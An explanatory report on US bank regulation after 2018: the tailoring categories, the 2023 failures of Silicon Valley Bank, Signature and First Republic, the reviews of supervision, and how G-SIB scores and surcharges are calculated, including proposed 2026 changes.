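The main duties become stricter from Category IV to Category I, but short-term wholesale funding also affects some of them directly.

| Duty | I and II | III | IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve's stress test | Every year | Every year | Every two years |
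| Published results of the bank's own stress test | Every year | Every two years | None |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full | Full if short-term wholesale funding is $75 billion or more; otherwise 85 per cent | 70 per cent if short-term wholesale funding is $50 billion or more; otherwise none |
| Bank's own liquidity test | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Liquidity data for the Federal Reserve | Daily | Daily if short-term wholesale funding is $75 billion or more; otherwise monthly | Monthly |
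| Limit on exposure to one company | Yes | Yes | No |

Category I banks also face the extra capital requirements for G-SIBs. Category II banks follow most of the international capital standards. Category III banks have simpler capital rules, but must hold capital equal to at least 3 per cent of all exposures. That requirement was new for some banks below $250 billion, so the 2019 rules were stricter for them in this respect.

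The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Changes to Applicability Thresholds for Regulatory Capital and Liquidity Requirements* (2019) relaxed the rules for other banks. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.) It let Category III banks leave most of their accumulated other comprehensive income out of their capital. This income includes unrealised gains and losses on securities that a bank may sell before they mature. If interest rates rise and those securities lose value, a bank that leaves out the losses can report almost the same capital as before. Smaller banks already had this option.

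Foreign business also became less likely to trigger the strictest rules. The threshold rose from $10 billion of foreign exposure to $75 billion of cross-jurisdictional activity, though the new measure also counts what the bank owes abroad.

Governor Lael Brainard cast the only vote against the rule. According to Deloitte's *Federal Reserve Board finalized tailoring Prudential Standards for foreign banking organizations*, she thought it offered too little benefit to justify the greater risk to financial stability. Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell replied that the toughest requirements still applied to the largest and most complex firms. His reply left open whether the added risk was justified for firms in Category IV, which included Silicon Valley Bank's parent when the bank failed in March 2023.

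### Three banks of the same size

Under the current rule, in eCFR's *Categorization of banking organizations*, three American banks that each have $180 billion of total assets and are not G-SIBs can fall into three different categories.

| Bank | Highest indicator other than size | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Regional lender | $40 billion of off-balance-sheet exposure | IV |
| Wholesale borrower | $80 billion of short-term wholesale funding | III |
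| International bank | $80 billion of cross-jurisdictional activity | II |

All three banks have at least $100 billion of assets but less than $250 billion, so size alone would place them in Category IV. The $75 billion triggers apply to any bank with at least $100 billion of assets. The international bank therefore meets the test for Category II. The wholesale borrower does not, but it meets one of the tests for Category III. The regional lender meets none of these tests and stays in Category IV.

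Suppose each bank would lose a net $30 billion of cash over 30 days if lenders withdrew their money. The liquidity coverage ratio would require the international bank and the wholesale borrower to each hold $30 billion of easily sold assets. The regional lender would be exempt because its short-term wholesale funding is below $50 billion. If that funding rose to $60 billion, the lender would stay in Category IV but would have to hold 70 per cent of the full amount, or $21 billion.

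Under the $50 billion threshold, the regional lender and the wholesale borrower would have faced the same milder liquidity requirement if neither had much foreign business. The 2019 rule treats them differently because their funding differs.

### Why the regulators rejected a single score

The regulators had also consulted on an alternative that would have sorted banks by size and by the score used to identify G-SIBs. Most commenters preferred separate indicators, which they considered simpler, more transparent and better suited to banks that are not G-SIBs. Some also objected that one version of the score had been calibrated for G-SIBs and compared banks with totals that were not updated each year.

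The regulators agreed that separate indicators were simpler, and noted that most of the banks already reported them. They kept the score only for identifying Category I banks. The Federal Reserve also rejected a suggestion to use a weighted average of the indicators, because each indicator reflects different risks and a high level of one should be enough to justify stricter rules. With an average, a bank could offset very unstable funding by having little foreign business, even though that would not help it if its lenders withdrew their money.

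Separate triggers have the opposite weakness, because they miss the combined risk of several indicators that are each just below the threshold. A bank with $180 billion of assets and $74 billion on each of the four other indicators would be in Category IV. A bank of the same size with $76 billion of nonbank assets and almost nothing on the other three would be in Category III. A combined score would probably rank the first bank as riskier, and most people would agree.

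The choice therefore depends on which mistake is worse. Separate triggers make sense if a single weakness can bring down a bank, as a loss of funding can. A score is better for judging how much damage a bank's failure would do, since the bank's size, foreign business and links with other firms can all add to the damage. The regulators used the score to identify the banks whose failure would do the most harm, and separate triggers for the rest. Separate triggers also let a bank see exactly how far it is from stricter rules, which helps it plan but makes the rules easier to avoid.

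### How much still depends on size

The 2019 rule kept the size thresholds and added other indicators. A bank with $95 billion of assets stays outside all four categories even if it has $80 billion of short-term wholesale funding, because the other indicators apply only to banks with at least $100 billion of assets. A bank with $250 billion or more is at least in Category III, however low it scores on the other indicators. Capital One had a low G-SIB score but would have been in Category III on size alone.

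The additional indicators can only move a bank into a stricter category. They keep some risky banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets under stricter rules, when section 401 would otherwise have released them along with safe banks. They cannot exempt a large bank that the size threshold covers by mistake.

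## The bank failures of March 2023 as a test of the higher line

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023, and Signature Bank failed two days later. First Republic followed on 1 May. The American Prospect (2026) counts them among the four largest bank failures in United States history. All three had less than $250 billion in assets, the threshold that Congress had set five years earlier.

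| Bank | Total assets, end of 2022 | Uninsured share of deposits | Category under the 2019 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | $209 billion | 94 per cent | IV, through its parent company |
| Signature Bank | $110 billion | About 90 per cent | None, because it had no holding company |
| First Republic | $213 billion | 68 per cent | None, because it had no holding company |

Signature and First Republic had no holding companies, so they would have been exempt from nearly all the enhanced standards even under the old $50 billion threshold. SVB is the only one of the three banks for which the 2018 Act changed much, and most of the argument since then has been about it.

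Some critics say $250 billion was too high. Others say regulators chose the wrong indicators of risk for banks below that size, or that supervisors did not act on what they already knew. All three could be true, but they call for different remedies. Lowering the threshold does not fix a badly chosen indicator, and neither a lower threshold nor a better indicator helps if supervisors are reluctant to use the powers they have.

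### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

SVB's customers were mainly technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invested in them. As money flowed into start-ups, the bank tripled in size, from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, according to *Supervision And Regulation*, Barr's testimony to Congress as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. About 94 per cent of its deposits by value were above the federal insurance limit of $250,000 per customer.

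The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. Such bonds lose value when rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 per cent a year is worth about 76 per cent of its face value once similar new bonds pay 4.5 per cent. SVB classified most of its bonds as "held to maturity", and accounting rules let a bank leave losses on those bonds out of its reported capital. It had also removed hedges, contracts that would have offset some of the loss.

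On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling securities and wanted to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. The actual and expected withdrawals together equaled about four-fifths of SVB's deposits at the end of 2022, which Europa Press' *La Fed concluye que debió detectar vulnerabilidades en Silicon Valley Bank* puts at $175.4 billion. Examiners had thought the bank could survive an outflow of $16 billion in one day, according to the California regulator's account in the National Law Review. SVB was unprepared to borrow quickly from the Federal Reserve.

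Insured depositors have little reason to join a run, but uninsured depositors can lose a great deal by staying and almost nothing by leaving early. Analysts disagree about whether social media sped up the run on Silicon Valley Bank. Kiplinger's *Did Tweets Help Crash Silicon Valley Bank?* describes a study by five academics that linked Twitter activity to the run, while consultants who worked on a 2026 review found that 96 per cent of the online discussion came after the failure was inevitable.

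### Why officials protected every depositor

When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) must normally choose the method that costs its insurance fund least, which often leaves uninsured depositors with losses. The law allows a "systemic risk exception" if following that rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must each recommend the exception by a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president. On 12 March they approved the exception for SVB and Signature, and the government guaranteed all deposits at both banks.

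Customers were also moving money out of other midsize banks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank execs and itself in bank failure* (2023). If SVB's uninsured depositors had lost money, every company with a large balance at a similar bank would have had a reason to withdraw it, and many start-ups might have been unable to pay their staff. Barr wrote that contagion from SVB "posed systemic consequences not contemplated by the Federal Reserve's tailoring framework" (quoted in Blockworks). Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post and disagrees with him about much else, also said the contagion had threatened the wider banking system, according to Dünya's *Fed Başkan Yardımcısından SVB itirafı*.

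In 2023, unlike in 2008, the Federal Reserve (2023) considered the banking system as a whole "sound and resilient", although rising rates had reduced the value of many banks' bonds. The 2023 failures are therefore better evidence than the 2008 rescues that a bank with well under $250 billion in assets can endanger others. They don't prove it, because officials had to decide over a weekend and nobody knows how far the run would have spread without the guarantee.

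### Whether the $250 billion line was too high

The Federal Reserve published its review of SVB, directed by Barr, on 28 April 2023. Its staff concluded that, without the changes of 2018 and 2019, SVB's parent would have faced stricter capital requirements, the full liquidity coverage ratio and a related rule on longer-term funding. The parent would also have had to run its own stress tests, take the Federal Reserve's test earlier and write a resolution plan.

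Under the 2019 rule, SVB's parent was fully exempt from the liquidity coverage ratio because its short-term wholesale funding was below $50 billion. Staff estimated that, under the full ratio, the company would have been about 9 per cent short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17 per cent short in February 2023.

However, the higher size threshold did not remove the full ratio. The estimate assumes that SVB's parent had reached the old trigger of $10 billion of foreign exposure, which regulators replaced in 2019. On size alone, it would have faced the milder version of the ratio, which required only 70 per cent of the full amount, and it would have passed with shortfalls of 9 and 17 per cent.

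Meeting the full ratio would not have enabled SVB to cover the run either. The ratio assumes ordinary companies withdraw 40 per cent of their uninsured deposits over 30 days. SVB's customers withdrew nearly a quarter of all its deposits in one day and were about to take most of the rest. Still, a bank that reported a shortfall in December would have had to find more cash or safer funding months before the run, and its supervisors would have had a clear breach to act on.

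The other old rules might not have helped much. The Federal Reserve's harshest stress-test scenario in 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall, so it would not have tested SVB's main weakness. Stricter capital rules would have counted losses on bonds that the bank might sell before maturity, but SVB had classified most of its bonds as held-to-maturity.

The Federal Reserve's staff acknowledged that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", but thought the requirements would probably have made Silicon Valley Bank more resilient. RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the passage. *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, argues that the 2018 changes had little to do with the collapse.

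The failures are good evidence that $250 billion was too high if the threshold was meant to identify banks whose failure could harm the system, but they are much weaker evidence that a lower threshold would have saved SVB.

### Whether the indicators were the wrong ones

No size threshold would have detected SVB's concentrated deposits. According to the California regulator, SVB had the highest share of uninsured deposits of any American bank with at least $50 billion in assets. But uninsured deposits were not among the indicators in the 2019 rule.

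The closest indicator was short-term wholesale funding, but SVB scored low on it because the measure gives a company's deposit much less weight than a loan from a financial firm. None of the indicators measured losses from rising interest rates.

The uninsured share of deposits, which in hindsight looks like an obvious indicator to add, would by itself also pick out custodians such as State Street, which hold mostly uninsured deposits and did not fail in 2023. First Republic failed with a much lower uninsured share than SVB. SVB was in such danger because its depositors could withdraw at once and its unrealised losses were larger than its capital, and separate triggers can miss that combination.

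There is therefore strong evidence that the indicators left out something important. But three failures, all during the same rise in interest rates, are too few to show which measure regulators should have used or where they should have set the trigger.

### Whether supervisors failed to act on what they knew

Supervisors had plenty of information about SVB. According to the Federal Reserve, SVB's parent had to test its liquidity every quarter and, from January 2022, report liquidity data every month. Barr told Congress that the bank repeatedly failed its own tests and responded partly by changing the assumptions. When it collapsed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, compared with about ten at similar banks. In November 2022 examiners issued a finding on interest rate risk and planned to downgrade the bank's rating, but the bank collapsed first.

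Supervisors were also slow to adapt to the bank's growth. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) concluded that the approach to supervising SVB as a regional bank had not evolved with the bank's risks. The Federal Reserve supervises banks in groups defined partly by size, so a bank that grows quickly can become much riskier before it moves to a team used to larger banks.

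Barr's team blamed the rule changes for part of the delay. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the review concludes that tailoring and a shift in supervisory policy had lowered standards, increased complexity and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive. If that is right, the weaker rules and the supervisors' hesitation were not separate causes. But the team wrote its review in under seven weeks and acknowledged, in the Federal Reserve's *2023 April SVB Preface* (2023), that longer work might lead to different conclusions. Central Banking's *Fed's Bowman questions Barr's bank failures report* records Bowman's objection in June 2023 that the Fed board's other members had not reviewed the report before publication.

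The Federal Reserve later hired an outside firm, Starling Advisory Group, to re-examine the failures, and Bowman announced its preliminary findings on 18 September 2026. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling concluded that supervisors knew, or should have known, about the bank's serious weaknesses by March 2022. It attributed supervisors' delay in acting partly to confusion over who had authority to decide and partly to a longstanding "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. Bowman said that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, had caused the delay.

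Starling's findings do not yet add much new evidence. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary report as an assessment of the conclusions of three earlier government reviews. The Federal Reserve had not released the full report when Bowman announced the findings.

Critics also questioned the firm's independence. Senators said in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Starling appeared to be "deeply connected" to Quarles, the architect of the 2019 changes, and noted that Bowman had voted for those changes. Starling's founder replied that the firm focused on "facts, not politics", according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. Barr was not neutral either, because he was reviewing his own institution and wanted stronger rules.

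Evidence from before the 2018 changes supports one part of Starling's account. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog points out that reviewers had already found supervisors too averse to risk after the 2008 crisis. Tailoring therefore cannot have created that problem, though it may have made it worse.

Even if Bowman is right about the cause of the delay, the rules may still have been too weak. SVB had grown to $211 billion and invested heavily in long-term bonds by the end of 2021, before the date by which Starling thinks supervisors should have understood the danger. Stricter liquidity rules might have discouraged some of those purchases, even if they would not have made examiners act sooner in 2022.

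Bowman's response focused on how the Federal Reserve makes decisions. On 6 October 2026 she announced that it would organise supervision into five regions instead of twelve districts, with one leader accountable for each, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). She also said the Federal Reserve would consider changes to the tailoring rule.

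In a speech in Bangkok on 14 October, Bowman said that supervisors had known about SVB's interest rate and liquidity risks at least nine months before it failed. She said they had raised 54 matters with the bank since 2019, but none addressed those core risks. The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* reports both claims. Her claim about the 54 matters is hard to reconcile with the November 2022 finding on interest rate risk, unless she counted only findings that told the bank to reduce the risk itself. She also defended tailoring as a way to focus attention on a bank's most important risks, considering its business model and links with other firms as well as its size.

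In *Artificial Intelligence and Improving Bank Supervision*, a newspaper column published in Arabic, Amit Seru argues that supervisors lacked will more than information. A supervisor who acts and turns out to be wrong may face immediate criticism from politicians and bankers. If the supervisor waits, the problem may go away, or emerge much later, when it is hard to say who was responsible. Seru thinks Bowman's reforms do not remove this incentive to wait.

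Supervisors' failure to act on what they knew is the best supported of the three explanations, because Barr and Bowman both accept it even though they disagree over tailoring. The rules still matter, because when a bank clearly breaches a numerical requirement, an examiner can demand a change without having to prove that the bank is in danger. It is unclear from the record whether examiners would have enforced a stricter requirement on SVB, since the bank repeatedly failed the liquidity tests it already had and supervisors still rated it well through the summer of 2022.

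## How global systemically important banks are scored

A bank's G-SIB score estimates how much damage its failure would do to the world's financial system and economy, not how likely it is to fail. Two banks with the same business get the same score, even if one manages its risks carelessly. The score therefore could not have predicted the failures of three American banks in the spring of 2023, none of which was a G-SIB, or UBS's takeover that year of Credit Suisse, which was.

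The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, published the first version of the method in 2011. The Committee considered using statistical models of systemic risk instead, according to *Global systemically important banks*, the chapter of its rules that sets out the method. It decided that the models were too early in their development and might miss some of the ways a bank matters to others.

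The Committee has revised the method twice. *G-SIB denominators and scores dynamics* (Libertucci, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes both revisions in a review of the first ten years. The 2013 version introduced a formal calculation, capped one category and fixed the cut-off score. Supervisors first calculated scores this way in 2014, and the extra capital requirement took full effect in 2019. The 2018 version added an indicator for trading volume, began to count derivatives with foreign parties as cross-border business, and included insurance subsidiaries in several indicators. Supervisors first used it on end-2021 data, a year later than planned because of the pandemic.

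### Which banks the Committee scores

Size largely determines which banks receive a score, even though the score is meant to improve on size as a measure of systemic importance. The sample consists of the 75 largest banks in the world by total exposures, any other bank that was a G-SIB the year before, and banks that national supervisors choose to add. Total exposures are a broader measure than total consolidated assets because they include derivatives and promises to lend.

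Banks outside the sample with exposures above €200 billion must publish the same data, but the Committee does not score them. At the end of 2024 this group included M&T, according to the Basel Committee's results page, *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. Northern Trust was too small for either group, so the size test excludes it before anyone counts the securities it holds for clients. Its score of 56 for 2015 suggests it would not have been a G-SIB anyway.

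A more serious problem is that business can move to banks outside the sample. Libertucci and colleagues combined the figures for the sample with those for unscored banks above €200 billion. Between 2013 and 2022, the unscored banks' share of the total rose from 2 to 14 per cent for hard-to-value assets and from 3 to 12 per cent for securities held for trading or available for sale. Part of the increase reflects the fixed threshold, which more banks cross as prices rise and economies grow. The two groups together grew from 86 banks to 107.

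Bommasani and colleagues suggested an initial filter for AI that would put the steps in the same order as the bank method. The bank method shows that anything such a filter leaves out gets a closer look only if an official asks for one.

### Five categories and one formula

The score has five categories, each worth 20 per cent.

| Category | Indicators | Why the Committee included it |
|---|---|---|
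| Size | Total exposures | Other banks cannot quickly take over a very large bank's business, and its failure damages confidence |
| Interconnectedness | Money owed by other financial firms; money owed to them; the bank's own securities held by investors | Losses spread along contracts between firms |
| Substitutability | Securities held in custody for clients; payments; sales of new shares and bonds arranged for others; trading volume | Customers may struggle to find the same service elsewhere |
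| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives; Level 3 assets; securities held for trading or available for sale | A complex bank takes longer and costs more to wind down |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Money owed by parties abroad; money owed to them | Authorities in several countries have to coordinate |

The scoring uses the notional amount of derivatives, the sum on which payments are calculated, which is usually far larger than what either side could lose. Level 3 assets seldom trade, so the bank has to estimate their value with models.

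For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for the whole sample:

indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ sample total) × 10,000

Multiplying by 10,000 turns the share into basis points. For example, the sample's total exposures were €112,282 billion at the end of 2024, so a bank with €2,000 billion had 1.78 per cent of the total and scored 178 on size.

Supervisors then average the indicator scores within each category. In the 2013 version every indicator in a category counted equally, but the 2018 revision changed the weights within substitutability when it added trading volume. The final score is the average of the five categories, rounded to a whole number:

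score = (size + interconnectedness + substitutability + complexity + cross-jurisdictional activity) ÷ 5

Substitutability counts for no more than 500 in this formula, however high the bank's actual figure is.

### Buckets, extra capital and the 2026 list

A bank with a score of 130 or more is a G-SIB. The score also places it in a "bucket" that determines how much extra capital it needs. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created in 2009 to coordinate financial regulation, publishes the list each November. Portfolio.hu's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) gives the latest list, which came out on 25 November 2026.

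| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5 per cent | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5 per cent | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0 per cent | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5 per cent | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
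| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0 per cent | Bank of Communications, Bank of New York Mellon, BPCE, Deutsche Bank, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto Dominion, Wells Fargo |

The percentages apply to risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. A bank in bucket 2 with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets must hold an extra $15 billion of capital as common equity, which is mainly shareholders' money. Regulators deliberately keep bucket 5 empty. The large step up to 3.5 per cent is meant to discourage the biggest banks from growing into it.

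The 29 banks are the same as in 2025, and only two changed buckets. BNP Paribas moved up from bucket 2 to bucket 3, and MUFG moved down from bucket 2 to bucket 1. The FSB attributed the score changes largely to changes in the banks' own activities, above all in complexity. BNP Paribas has until 1 January 2028 to meet its higher requirement. A lower requirement normally applies immediately, but the national authority can delay it.

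Banks on the list also have other duties, which the FSB (2025) set out with the previous year's list. G-SIBs must have enough capital and long-term debt to absorb losses if they fail, so that investors pay for the rescue instead of taxpayers. They must also plan for their own resolution and meet higher standards of risk management. For American banks, the percentages in the table are only a minimum, because the Federal Reserve uses its own method to set their extra capital.

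Consider a bank with these category scores: 300 for size, 250 for interconnectedness, 800 for substitutability, 200 for complexity and 150 for cross-jurisdictional activity. With the cap, substitutability counts as 500:

(300 + 250 + 500 + 200 + 150) ÷ 5 = 280

The bank is in bucket 2 and needs 1.5 per cent of extra capital. Without the cap, it would be in bucket 3 and need 2.0 per cent:

(300 + 250 + 800 + 200 + 150) ÷ 5 = 340

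If the bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, the cap lowers its capital requirement by $5 billion. Its size contributes only 60 of the 280 points.

### What the cap shows about weights

The Committee added the cap after testing the method on three years of data from banks. It found that for banks that dominate payments, custody or the sale of new securities, substitutability affected the results more than it had intended.

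This happened even though all five categories had the same weight. The scores for each indicator add up to 10,000 across the sample, but they can be spread evenly or concentrated in a few banks. Many banks have large exposures, so few can have a very high share of the total. If a handful of banks do most of the world's custody business, each gets a very high score on that indicator.

The Committee gives the example of a bank that holds a fifth of all securities in custody and so scores 2,000 on that indicator. Under the 2013 weights, custody was a third of the substitutability category and a fifteenth of the whole score. The indicator alone would have contributed 133 points, enough to make the bank a G-SIB even if it scored zero on every other indicator. The cap now limits the category to 100 points, so no bank can become a G-SIB through substitutability alone.

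The drawback of the cap is that a bank that has reached it can take on more payments or custody business without raising its score. The Committee's only stated reason for the cap was that the category had more influence than it intended, and the cap is not based on evidence that custodians do less damage than their scores implied. The Committee also chose the equal weights, and it could see their effect only after it had collected the data and calculated the scores.

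Anyone who combines several measures of risk is likely to find that giving each the same percentage weight does not give each the same influence on the score, and that the difference is hard to predict before there are data from actual firms.

### How one bank's score depends on the others

Because each score is a share of a total, a bank's score can rise when the total shrinks, even if the bank itself has not changed. The banks in the sample held €640 trillion of privately negotiated derivatives at the end of 2013 and €522 trillion at the end of 2020. A bank that held €30 trillion throughout would have seen its score on this indicator rise from 469 to 575. That would have added about seven points to its overall score, enough to move a bank near a boundary into a higher bucket.

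Exchange rates also affect scores. Banks convert their figures into euros, so a bank's share of the sample total rises when its home currency strengthens against the others. A bookkeeping correction at one bank changes that total and therefore every other bank's score.

G-SIB scores do not reflect growth that all the banks share. Libertucci and colleagues point out that if every bank in the sample doubled all its amounts, no score would change, although the banks would be larger relative to the world economy. Using the official method, they found that the average score fell by 12 points, or 5 per cent, between 2013 and 2022, mostly because of lower complexity. When they kept the sample totals and exchange rates at their 2013 values, the average fell at first but ended higher than it started. When they let the totals grow in line with world GDP or with the assets of the world's banks, the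 average fell.

The fall relative to GDP is the most useful of these results because it does not depend on how the other banks in the sample behaved. It suggests that the largest banks became less important to the world economy over that period, even though they grew in absolute terms.

The shares add up to 10,000, so 75 banks would have an average score of 133 before the cap, just above the cut-off of 130. Because the scores only compare banks with each other, the list of G-SIBs would not change if every bank in the world became half as large. The scores therefore can't be used to tell whether the banking system as a whole has become safer.

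### How closely size tracks the other indicators

All the indicators are amounts rather than ratios, so a large bank tends to score highly on most of them. A bank that doubled every part of its business while other banks stayed the same size would nearly double its score. The correlation between trading assets and total assets that the Federal Reserve reported in 2019 is weak evidence of the same link between size and score.

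Size is much less useful for predicting which banks are G-SIBs near the cut-off. In June 2017 U.S. Bancorp had almost twice as many assets as State Street, but only State Street was a G-SIB. State Street is still on the latest list, for 2026, but U.S. Bancorp, PNC, Truist and Capital One are not, even though all four were large enough to be in the sample at the end of 2024.

The indicators can also move in opposite directions over time. Between 2013 and 2022 the sample's total exposures grew by 55 per cent, while the notional amount of derivatives fell by about 5 per cent. Derivatives fell by 10.5 per cent at G-SIBs but rose by 30 per cent at the other banks in the sample, which started from a much lower level.

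The evidence therefore supports using size to choose which banks to examine, since a bank with small amounts of everything is unlikely to endanger the world economy. It does not support using size alone to decide which of those banks need extra capital. No size threshold could have included State Street without also including U.S. Bancorp, which was larger.

### When supervisors can override the score

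Supervisors can add a bank that scores below 130 to the list or propose a different score for a bank, but the Basel Committee expects them to do so only in exceptional cases. They must base their argument on the damage the bank's failure would do, not on how likely it is to fail or how well its home country can wind banks down. The evidence must be well documented and verifiable. It can include indicators that banks report but that do not enter the score, or facts that are hard to quantify, such as a major restructuring.

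A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it, and the reverse is true for authorities in other countries. The Committee explains this by saying that it sets minimum standards, but the rule also makes it harder for a supervisor to favour its own country's banks or penalise a foreign competitor.

Authorities apply judgement only after supervisors have collected the data and calculated every score. The relevant authorities propose changes, the Committee makes recommendations, and the FSB and national authorities decide. A bank can therefore see what the formula alone would have produced, and anyone who wants a different result has to explain it. This limits the arbitrary decisions that defenders of the $50 billion threshold feared, but it also means judgement rarely corrects for what the indicators leave out.

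### The report that makes the scores possible

Banks already reported their total assets to supervisors, but they did not report many of the other indicators. In the United States, they now do so on the Systemic Risk Report (form FR Y-15), which provides data needed to calculate their scores. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to change the American scoring method, describes the form and its uses.

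Bank holding companies with at least $100 billion of total consolidated assets file the form every quarter. So do most savings and loan holding companies of that size, foreign banks with at least $100 billion of assets in the United States, and any smaller American G-SIB. The form collects comparable data on banks' structure, activities and funding, and much of this data is not available elsewhere.

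The Federal Reserve also uses the form to sort banks into the tailoring rule's categories, look for other firms that may be systemically important, and judge how a proposed merger would affect the financial system. A size threshold therefore determines which banks must supply the information supervisors need to assess factors other than size.

Early data from the form varied in quality because banks were still setting up their systems and controls. When the Federal Reserve adopted its scoring rule in 2015, banks had not yet reported some of the indicators, including short-term wholesale funding. The Federal Reserve had to base the funding indicator's weight on estimates, and the weight turned out to be wrong.

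### The second American method

American banks have two scores. Method 1 is close to the Basel method, with the same five categories and the same cut-off of 130, but it still uses twelve indicators. A bank in Category I, II or III of the tailoring rule has to calculate this score every year. If the result makes it a G-SIB, it must also calculate a method 2 score, and the higher of the two resulting surcharges applies. ("Surcharge" is the American term for the extra capital.)

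Method 2 replaces substitutability with short-term wholesale funding, for which the Basel method has no equivalent indicator. The Federal Reserve added it because banks that lost such funding in the crisis of 2007 to 2009 were forced to sell assets, and those sales spread trouble through the financial system.

The other difference is that in method 2 the bank converts each amount into points by multiplying it by a fixed coefficient, instead of dividing it by the current total for the world's largest banks. The coefficients come from averages of those totals for 2012 and 2013. The Federal Reserve wanted a bank's score to depend only on what the bank does, so that the bank could predict its surcharge and plan its capital.

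The funding indicator has its own formula, in which both amounts are averages over the year:

funding score = 350 × weighted short-term wholesale funding ÷ risk-weighted assets

For example, a bank with $200 billion of weighted funding and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets scores 70. If it then adds $250 billion of risk-weighted assets without changing its funding, its score falls to 56. Its surcharge may go down even though it has taken on more risk and its funders could still withdraw as much money as before.

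Method 2 uses bands of 100 points, like the Basel buckets, and the surcharge rises by half a percentage point with each band. Suppose the bank in the earlier example scores 280 under method 1 and 450 under method 2. It would need 1.5 per cent of extra capital under method 1 and 2.5 per cent under method 2, so the higher requirement applies.

### The changes proposed in March 2026

On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6 to 1 to propose a revised surcharge rule and other changes to capital requirements, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). Most of the scoring changes concern method 2.

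| Feature | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients for the four categories other than funding | Fixed since 2015 | Divided by 1.2, then adjusted every year for economic growth and inflation |
| Funding score | Depends on the ratio of funding to risk-weighted assets | Depends on the dollar amount of funding |
| Funding's share of the G-SIBs' total method 2 scores | About 30 per cent | About 20 per cent |
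| Nine indicators, including derivatives and custody | Amount on 31 December | Average of daily or monthly amounts over the year |
| Steps in the method 2 surcharge | 0.5 percentage points for every 100 points | 0.1 percentage points for every 20 points |

Smaller steps make each boundary matter less. A bank with a method 2 score of 329 now has a surcharge of 1.5 per cent, and one more point raises it to 2.0 per cent. Under the proposal, its surcharge would be 1.7 per cent at 329 and 1.8 per cent at 330. The change would raise surcharges for banks just below a current boundary and lower them for banks just above one, without lowering surcharges overall.

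Both methods would use averages. Under the current rule, a bank can lower its score by shrinking an indicator for the last day of the year. The Federal Reserve chose daily figures for items that banks can trade easily, such as derivatives, and monthly figures for items harder to adjust or measure, such as Level 3 assets. Only G-SIBs, which have the strongest reason to manage the figures, would have to average daily and monthly data. Banks in Categories II and III would average their four quarterly figures.

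The proposal would also count private equity funds, asset managers and exchange-traded funds as financial institutions, so a bank's dealings with them would count toward its interconnectedness indicators. This change would apply to every bank that files the FR Y-15.

The division by 1.2 is harder to justify. The Federal Reserve compared the two scores for the eight American G-SIBs and found that their combined method 2 scores rose by 18 per cent between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, while their method 1 scores fell by 3 per cent. The Federal Reserve concluded that the gap of about 20 percentage points reflected growth in the economy and the financial system rather than growth in risk, and it set the factor of 1.2 to remove that gap.

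That argument relies on method 1 as the measure of true systemic risk. But method 1 compares American G-SIBs with other large banks, so their scores would also stay flat if all of these banks had become riskier together. The Federal Reserve's own figures show that the eight banks' assets have grown faster since 2020 than their earlier trend. Some correction for inflation and growth is clearly reasonable, because otherwise a bank's score would rise even if it only kept pace with the economy, but the evidence for a correction of this size is much weaker. For a bank with 360 points from the four categories, the change removes 60 points, which lowers its capital requirement by 0.3 percentage points under the new steps.

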